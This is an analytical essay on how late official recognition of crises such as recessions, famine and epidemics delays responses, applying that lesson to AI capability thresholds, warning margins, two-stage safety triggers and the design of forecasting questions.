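Recessions offer a reason to worry less about late recognition, because the officials with the most power to soften a recession don't wait for the committee that dates it. The US Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, three months before the economic peak that the committee later identified. By the time the committee announced the recession in December 2008, the Fed had lowered its target rate from 5.25% to 1%. In 2001 it cut the rate from 6.5% to 2% before the committee declared a recession, and in 2020 it cut the rate almost to zero twelve weeks before the declaration.

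The Fed can act early because it responds to employment, inflation and its own forecasts, and no law tells it to wait for an official recession. A recognition lag does much more harm when money, legal powers or duties depend on the official announcement. As a rough estimate,

cost of the lag ≈ *H* × *w* × *e*

Here *H* is the harm that occurs during the lag, *w* is the share of the response that waits for recognition, and *e* is the share of the harm that a full response would have prevented. For the Fed, *w* is close to zero, so even a twelve-month lag does little harm. Suppose that 50,000 people die during a lag, half of the aid waits for a declaration, and the full aid would have prevented 40% of the deaths. The lag then causes 10,000 of those deaths. The formula leaves out harm that continues after the declaration because the response started late, which can be the larger part of the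 harm in an epidemic.

### Famine in Somalia

On July 20, 2011, the United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle, according to OCHA's *The UN declares famine in Somalia* (2011). Climate Hazards Center's *Famine Officially Declared in Somalia* lists three conditions for a declaration: at least 20% of people consume less than 2,100 kilocalories a day, 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die of hunger each day.

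The third condition guarantees a lag because it requires people to be dying already, at a rate of 100 a day in a district of 500,000. Measuring the death rate adds to the delay, because the surveys asked households about deaths over the previous three months. If deaths are rising steadily, the three-month average matches the death rate about six weeks before the interview. In July 2011 the three surveys in Lower Shabelle found 4.3 to 6.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day, two to three times the threshold, so the region had probably crossed the threshold well before the surveys.

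*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths from October 2010 to April 2012, about half of them among children under five. Other ways of estimating the normal death rate gave totals as low as 143,000. On the main estimate, the emergency caused more than 20,000 deaths a month from May to October 2011, so at least 53,000, or a fifth of the total, came between May 1 and the declaration. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* puts the peak at about 30,000 a month from May to August, which would raise the share to 31%. Neither figure includes deaths from October 2010 to April 2011, so the true share of deaths before the declaration is higher.

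An earlier declaration would not have prevented all of these deaths. Forecasters had issued 16 special warnings, starting in August 2010, and warned in March 2011 that famine was likely if the next rains failed, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) blame the war above all for turning a food crisis into a famine. Fighting and restrictions on relief agencies kept aid from most of the people who needed it, and a declaration in May would not have removed those obstacles.

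The declaration did, however, trigger an international response, according to The Independent's *Somalia*, which also reported the UN's admission that people had died because the declaration came late. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) quotes Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, as saying "we could have done more before famine was declared". He was criticizing the wait to act, whatever the date of the declaration.

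Drought struck Somalia again a decade later. In 2022 analysts projected famine in parts of the country, and donors increased aid even though the UN never declared a famine. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates 71,100 excess deaths relative to 2015–16 death rates (95% interval 28,200 to 125,100) from January 2022 to June 2024. That is about 0.4% of the country's population, while the earlier emergency killed 4.6% of people in southern and central Somalia. The two figures cover different areas and the war had changed, so the difference is only weak evidence that acting before a declaration saved lives.

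### Ebola and COVID-19

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts. WHO declared one for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa on August 8, 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. By then almost 1,000 people had died, according to the German broadcaster DW.

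The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an outside review requested by WHO's governing board, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. Experienced WHO staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had raised the alarm, and in April WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented". In Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015), Ashish Jha, who served on a separate panel, said that people at WHO knew by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control. The expert committee first met on August 6 and took two days to agree unanimously that this was an emergency, so almost all of the delay came before anyone asked the committee.

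Much of the response waited for the declaration. The review panel found that WHO activated many of its existing procedures late because of its judgments about whether to declare an emergency. MSF's president, Joanne Liu, told the medical journal CMAJ that without an earlier trigger "we're always going to wait for the catastrophe to happen".

About 11,300 people died in the whole epidemic, so more than 90% of the recorded deaths came after the declaration. The delay could still have added to those deaths, because each patient can infect others. WHO researchers estimated in September 2014 that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, responders who start three months late face an outbreak more than 13 times as large.

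WHO officials also had reasons to hesitate. They worried about challenging governments and damaging trade. More than 40 countries did impose restrictions beyond those WHO recommended, which hurt the affected countries' economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. WHO also had no intermediate alert short of a full declaration. It replied that its member states could discuss creating one, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Ebola/EVD* (2015), but there was still none when COVID-19 appeared.

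WHO's committee on COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and disagreed about whether the outbreak was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, partly because few cases had appeared outside China and they had only a yes-or-no choice. WHO declared an emergency a week later, on January 30, after the virus had begun to spread between people in other countries. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week, although wider testing explains some of the increase.

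An independent review led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by January 22, 2020. It was more critical of how governments responded to the declaration, calling February a lost month because many waited to see what would happen. Some acted only after WHO began using the word "pandemic" on March 11. The declaration gave governments a reason to act but did not compel them to, so most of the delay came after the emergency had been recognized.

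### Influenza in 1976 and 2009

Acting on early evidence can also go badly. In February 1976 a soldier at the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought might resemble the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Later tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230 soldiers. In March President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate every American, although nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base.

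The virus never spread. The government had vaccinated more than 40 million people by mid-December, but it stopped because some of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the vaccine caused about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million people.

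Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable in March because a vaccine takes months to make. The case for injecting it was much weaker in October, after eight months without further spread. Stockpiling the vaccine would have cost money but caused no paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for the government in 1978, criticized officials for treating manufacture and vaccination as one decision and for not planning when to reconsider.

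In 2009, WHO declared an international emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus on April 25 and a pandemic on June 11, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. This was not a false alarm, because WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus had spread, regardless of its severity. But the declaration was controversial because most cases were mild and some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, and many ended up with doses they could not use.

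In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and the medical journal BMJ reported that some of WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies. In 2011 a review committee chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticized WHO's complicated definition of a pandemic and its decision to keep its advisers' names secret. The pandemic's severity became clearer only later, when a 2012 study estimated that 151,700 to 575,400 people had died in the first year, compared with about 18,500 deaths confirmed by laboratories.

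The criticism probably contributed to the next error, WHO's delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014. The Ebola panel listed the criticism among the reasons for that delay. If an early warning makes officials reluctant to issue the next one, the first warning is responsible for some of the harm from the later delay, even if it was correct.

### How much AI changes during a lag

Like the Fed, some AI companies already act before a milestone is recognized, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But some duties begin only after recognition, including the incident reports that California and New York require.

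AI can change a lot during such a lag. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a lag of *L* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/3.6</sup>

The table applies this to the recession committee's lags. For comparison, the last column uses a doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives as the trend in its original data for 2019 to 2025.

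| Lag | In recession dating | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Fastest announcement | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7.3 months | Average for peaks | 4.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 15.2 months | Average for troughs | 19 times | 4.5 times |
| 21 months | Slowest announcement | 57 times | 8 times |

The time horizon of public models is now up to 27 hours. If the faster trend continued, it would reach about 110 hours (nearly three working weeks) after 7.3 months and about 500 hours (roughly three months of full-time work) after 15.2 months.

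These figures assume that the doubling time stays constant and that recognizing an AI milestone takes as long as dating a recession. The lag might be only weeks for an ability that developers test for before release. The 15-month figure is more relevant to a milestone such as transformative AI, where judges would have to see whether a change lasts.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put growth over 15.2 months between 14-fold and 26-fold. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects every model equally cancels out in comparisons between them.

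Such errors do matter for a policy that depends on a fixed threshold. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a policy had required action at 24 hours, that estimate could not have settled whether the model had reached the threshold.

### Why task length is not danger

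An AI system that can complete tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear goals, and that horizons vary widely between fields. Task length is measured by how long skilled people who are new to the project take, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an experienced employee's daily work.

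Equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for recent models, because the irregularity was between 2 and 30 minutes, and the usual assumption worked fairly well for other task lengths.

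Progress is also slower to appear where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure (about 12 minutes). The comparison relies on a reconstruction from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

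How closely a milestone is linked to danger depends on the threat. The ability to complete longer software tasks is directly relevant to cyberattacks, which often involve many steps of programming. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, since the main obstacle may be laboratory skill. Actual damage also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work, and whether defenders have equally good tools.

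The calculation is more useful for estimating how quickly evidence goes out of date. If a careful study takes 7.3 months and the trend holds, by the time it is finished the newest models will have about four times the horizon of the ones it tested. The study may still be right about the older models, but policymakers have to decide what to do about the new ones.

### What nobody can take back

Late recognition is especially harmful when people can't reverse what happened in the meantime. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw access once it recognizes a danger, but a developer that has published a model's weights (its parameters) can't. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, explains that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that anyone with technical access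 can remove its safeguards.

Suppose a developer discovers seven months after releasing a model that it can help with a serious attack. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, effective new safeguards would limit the exposure to those seven months, but if the weights are public or have been stolen, the exposure would continue indefinitely.

One objection is that a single open release may matter only briefly. If another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, holding back the first one delays public access to those capabilities by at most six months. That delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model can find, but it would help little if nobody prepared. Holding back also has drawbacks, because outside researchers can study open models more thoroughly and smaller companies can build on them without depending on a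 few large suppliers.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a release through a company's own service.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition was guided by more than 100 independent experts (barnoldlaw, 2026), calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

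This is harder than WHO's problem with Ebola, because WHO had good evidence by the spring of 2014 and failed to act on it, while convincing evidence about AI may not exist yet. Some of it might come only from an actual disaster. Greater access to confidential evidence would help, but it would not always be enough. METR saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and much of it still had several plausible interpretations.

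A critic of early action can reply that premature rules also do lasting harm. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people below. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it also discouraged work on quieter supersonic aircraft. It stayed in place for 52 years before a president ordered regulators to repeal it. A rule that limits training compute because compute is easy to measure could similarly persist after compute no longer indicates what models can do.

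Early rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and once it has paid for them, it has a reason to defend the rules. Delaying a useful system also harms people. If a rule holds back a better diagnostic tool by a year, some patients will be misdiagnosed, but nobody can tell which of them the tool would have helped, so public debate may give too little weight to those losses.

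These are strong arguments against broad, permanent rules based on weak evidence. They apply less to a narrow requirement, such as testing a model for help with biological weapons before publishing its weights, because an unnecessary test would do relatively little harm and a release can't be undone. But even a narrow rule needs a practical way to end. The US government could stop the 1976 vaccinations within eleven weeks of the first injection because its own officials ran the program. Repealing a law usually takes another vote, and by then some companies may have built their business around it.

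## How can questions and triggers be built for late recognition?

People who have to act before they are certain must decide how much evidence is enough. A road crew, for example, has to decide whether to spread salt before it knows whether the road will freeze. Weather forecasting has a standard answer to this problem, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work from 1952 and 1977.

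### When to act on a suspicion

Let *p* be the probability that an AI model has crossed a threshold. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss from failing to act after a real crossing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it is a mistake only if the model has not crossed. Not acting has an expected cost of *pL*. It is therefore better to act when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

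*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9, the rule is to act above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Meteorologists usually write the rule as *p* > *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of protection, which people pay whether or not the bad weather comes, and *L* is the whole loss from being unprotected. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) shows that, compared with a perfect decision, a miss costs an extra *L* − *C* and a false alarm costs an extra *C*. Substituting these into the first formula gives *C*/*L*, so the two versions agree.

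The same forecast can justify different decisions. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10%, so people should take precautions only if the precautions cost less than 10% of the loss they would prevent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to reviewing an answer that may contain a fault. At a 30% chance of a fault, a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

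Rule-out and confirmation standards both imply a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has made that judgment explicitly. If a company adds safeguards unless the chance of a crossing is below 5%, its cutoff is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. That would be very hard to defend for help with biological weapons, but easier for a large payment that nobody can recover.

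The ratio also depends on whose losses count. A company bears the losses from most false alarms itself, through lost sales and delayed products, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the company in the first example counted only a tenth of the harm from a miss, it would wait until the probability reached 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the cutoff.

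The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but sometimes a better test is coming. Suppose a decisive result will arrive in a month, and waiting for it would mean a loss of 0.75 units if the model has already crossed the threshold. If acting now means an unrecoverable loss of one unit, the cutoff rises from 10% to 1/(1 + 0.75), or 57%. If the precaution loses only a twelfth of a unit per month and the company can stop it when the result arrives, the cutoff is still 10%. Reversible measures, such as filters on a model's answers, therefore need much less evidence than irreversible ones.

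### Fewer false alarms mean longer delays

The action rule takes the probability as given, but that probability changes as test results come in. Statisticians use the term "quickest change detection" for the problem of noticing a change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. It works like this:

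1. For each new result, calculate how likely it would be if the change had happened, divide by how likely it would be if nothing had changed, and take the logarithm. A positive number is evidence of a change.
2. Add this number to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

A higher alarm level prevents some false alarms but delays real ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated data that shift after observation 500, too slightly to see by eye. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. With the level at 1, it would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

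In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no method can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms have to be rare. Lorden judged each method by its average delay in the worst case, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes the proof as the first optimality result for this version of the problem. The delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(1/*α*)/*D*

Here *α* is the rate of false alarms per observation, and *D* is the average amount of evidence in each observation after the change. (Statisticians call *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

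Suppose a laboratory tests the leading AI models once a month, and a change would raise the average score by one standard deviation of the monthly noise. For normally distributed scores, *D* is 0.5. If the laboratory accepts one false alarm every 100 months, the delay is about ln(100)/0.5, or 9.2 months. If it accepts only one every 1,000 months, the delay is about 13.8 months. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would double *D* and cut these delays to 4.6 and 6.9 months.

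Better evidence can reduce both errors, whereas more caution reduces one and increases the other. Access to companies' internal data is therefore especially valuable, but people also have to be able to interpret it, which was difficult with much of the confidential evidence METR saw at Anthropic.

Combining results over time also helps. The Shewhart chart, an older method, uses only the latest observation, so it can miss a small change that would be clear from ten observations together. A company that judges each new model only by that model's own scores loses information in the same way.

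AI milestones don't fully fit the theory. CUSUM needs a description of the data before and after the change, and nobody has data from after AGI arrives. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes a version for when these patterns are uncertain, but it generally detects changes more slowly than a test built for the correct patterns. AI abilities also tend to grow gradually, and only a few leading models come out each year, so the formula is more useful for understanding the tradeoff than for predicting the delay.

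A recent change in the pace of AI progress shows how long detection can take. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data on models released up to December 2025, found that progress on its index of AI capabilities became almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* followed in April 2026 and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The recognition lag was about 20 months for the first analysis and two years for the second. Some of that lag may exist only because nobody ran the analysis earlier. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain, since METR's time horizons point to October 2024.

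### How early should a warning come?

If developers need time to prepare safeguards, a warning has to come before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months, tests run every *T* months, and safeguards take *S* months to build. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, so the developer gets the warning *T* months later and finishes the safeguards *S* months after that. As a share of the dangerous level, the warning level should therefore be no higher than

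*w* = 2<sup>−(*T* + *S*)/*d*</sup>

Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks. If tests run every three months and safeguards take six months to build, the warning level must be set nine months ahead of the dangerous level. At that doubling time, the warning level is 2<sup>−9/3.6</sup>, or about 18%, of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were the ability to complete 100-hour tasks, the warning level would be the ability to complete 18-hour tasks.

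Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18% |
| Tests run every month | 26% |
| Safeguards take three months | 31% |
| Ability doubles every seven months | 41% |
| Safeguards are ready in advance | 56% |
| Tests may understate ability by a factor of 2.3 | 8% |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps much more than testing more often. METR earlier estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and ErnestScribbler found that the level of METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is plausible because, as of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

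A low warning level can also lead developers to build safeguards earlier than necessary. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, the model in the original example would take 17.5 months to go from the warning level to the dangerous one. The safeguards would be ready at least eight and a half months before anyone needed them.

The choice of measure can matter more than the margin. When Naam matched individual models, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace. If a company set the dangerous level using real work and the warning level using benchmarks, the mismatch could be twice the nine-month margin.

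Google DeepMind used a margin of this kind in its 2024 framework. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the margin was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, and the company planned to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. A model just below the alert level at one test could therefore reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to build safeguards. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If the three-month tests also detected gains from new training runs, the company would usually have more warning than in this worst case.

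The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits developers to a safety margin but doesn't give a number. The margin has to allow for improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They can express this estimate as a probability distribution and draw on aggregate forecasts, which gives AI forecasting a direct use in safety decisions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers still choose how much risk is acceptable.

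### Triggers that can be early without being final

Many of the failures with recessions, epidemics and AI models came from expecting one announcement to be both early and certain. A trigger can instead have two stages. A provisional warning starts cheap or reversible measures, and a final finding determines whether they continue. In the monthly testing example, a laboratory could issue the warning at the threshold that gives one false alarm every 100 months and the finding at the threshold that gives one every 1,000 months. The warning would come after about nine months and the finding after about 14.

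WHO had no such intermediate stage for Ebola or COVID-19. Google DeepMind already had alert levels for AI, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level. It is too early to judge the results.

The main danger of a provisional warning is that no one ever makes the final finding. Anthropic, for example, applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution but doesn't appear to have published a final finding on the model. A two-stage trigger should therefore specify who will make the final finding and by what date. If the evidence is still inconclusive on that date, those responsible should report that and set a new date.

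Automatic expiry is another way to stop a provisional measure from becoming permanent by neglect. It could have forced a much earlier review of the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a measure will be short, though. WHO's temporary recommendations in an international emergency lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and it was still renewing its polio recommendations more than ten years after declaring an emergency in 2014. Polio was still spreading, so each renewal may have been right.

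An expiry date can also end a measure that is still needed. In July 2023 a US program to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress did not extend it in time, although nobody had found that the threat was over. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but a senator objected to a quick vote. For a dangerous AI capability, it would be safer to require a public decision by a certain date and keep the safeguards in place until someone makes it. For a costly restriction based on weak evidence, automatic expiry is more reasonable.

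Duties can also increase in steps, so that less depends on any one boundary. Suppose extra testing costs 0.1 units and would prevent a loss of 2, safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a further loss of 3, and a pause costs 5 and would prevent a further loss of 4. Under the action rule, testing is worthwhile above a probability of about 5%, safeguards above 25% and a pause above 56%. With a single trigger for all three, a company would have to start the pause too early or the testing too late.

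METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, uses steps of this kind. It starts with cheap tests of general ability and adds more demanding measures as a model approaches hazardous levels. The EU's code allows developers to strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sets Anthropic the goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder" that rises with risk. GovAI notes that Anthropic's roadmap contains "no hard commitments", so this goal is not binding.

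However, every step adds a boundary that people can dispute or quietly move. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. Companies could check this before a threshold matters by giving independent groups the same evidence and comparing their answers. The groups would probably have disagreed about whether Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress had been met, because METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz summarizes, was compatible with a speed-up well below or well above twofold.

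### Questions that can survive until they resolve

Forecasting questions have a similar problem with single boundaries, and asking for a quantity instead of a yes or no can reduce it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest METR time horizon of any model at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, close to her original median.

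The answer to a yes-or-no question about 24 hours would have depended on a three-hour difference, far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. Cotra's forecast looks reasonable whether the true figure is 23 or 27 hours. However, METR's November figure came from new, harder tasks, so it may not be comparable with the measure she had in mind. A numerical question avoids an arbitrary cutoff but still depends on a working test.

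Asking several questions about different abilities would also show where progress is uneven. In Epoch AI's 2026 study, progress sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of a speed-up. A single question about AGI would hide that difference. However, with many questions, each one gets fewer forecasters, and somebody still has to decide what the answers imply about AGI.

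Naming replacement tests in advance protects a question when a contest ends or a benchmark becomes too easy. The earlier example needed four tests, each with a 10% chance of becoming unusable. Giving each test a substitute with the same risk would cut the chance of losing at least one condition from 34% to about 4%. This assumes independent failures, which is optimistic because models that master one test will often master its substitute soon afterward.

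When a source disappears, Metaculus staff already look for a functional equivalent, but they do it after forecasters have made their predictions. Listing acceptable substitutes in advance would be fairer to forecasters. Because the question writer may not know which tests will exist in ten years, the list should end with a rule for choosing a new one. One sensible rule is to require results from the same models on both the original test and its replacement. Even METR could not directly compare growth over the full period on its old and new task sets, because it had not retested the models from before 2023.

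Some conditions will need judgment no matter how carefully they are worded, so it helps to appoint the judges before anyone knows which answer they will favor. Metaculus can do this with a Resolution Council, and the olympiad market did it by naming Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The expert panel in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract is a weaker example because the companies never publicly named its members.

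Judges can leave, lose interest or acquire a stake in the outcome, especially over decades. Appointing an institution, or writing down how the judges will choose their successors, is therefore better than relying on particular people. Judges should also be independent of anyone who gains from the ruling. Anthropic took a step toward such independence in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

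If a question has a fixed ruling date, it can't stay open just because nobody has a reason to settle it. If a panel rules every six months, a crossing will wait an average of three months for a ruling after it becomes clear. Anthropic's regular risk reports work somewhat like this, but the company declared its research threshold met in a stock market filing, not in one of those reports. That suggests judges should also be able to rule between scheduled dates.

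The ruling date should be later than the deadline for the event, or late recognition will cause some correct forecasts to be scored as wrong. For comparison, an 18-month wait would have been long enough for the official announcement of every US business-cycle peak since 1980, but of only four of the six troughs.

The last remedy is to ask about the event and its recognition separately. A pair of questions on AGI could look like this:

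- **Event:** Will any AI system meet the listed criteria by December 31, 2028? A named panel will rule on June 30, 2030, using all the evidence available by then.
- **Recognition:** Will the same panel announce by December 31, 2028 that a system has met the criteria?

In the earlier example of a 50% chance of AGI and a 32.5% chance of an official "yes", separate questions would show both numbers, so readers would not have to guess one from the other. Forecasting sites already have questions about AGI and about companies' announcements of it, but these use different definitions and judges, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't measure the recognition lag.

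Good forecasters would wait longer to be rewarded on the event question. In a market that pays no interest, an extra 18 months would reduce the present value of a winning share by about 6% at a discount rate of 4% a year. The panel could still be wrong in 2030, particularly if the criteria allow different readings of AGI. But its members would have had 18 months to examine the evidence, and governments and companies would already have had a forecast, from the recognition question, of what they would officially know by the end of 2028.
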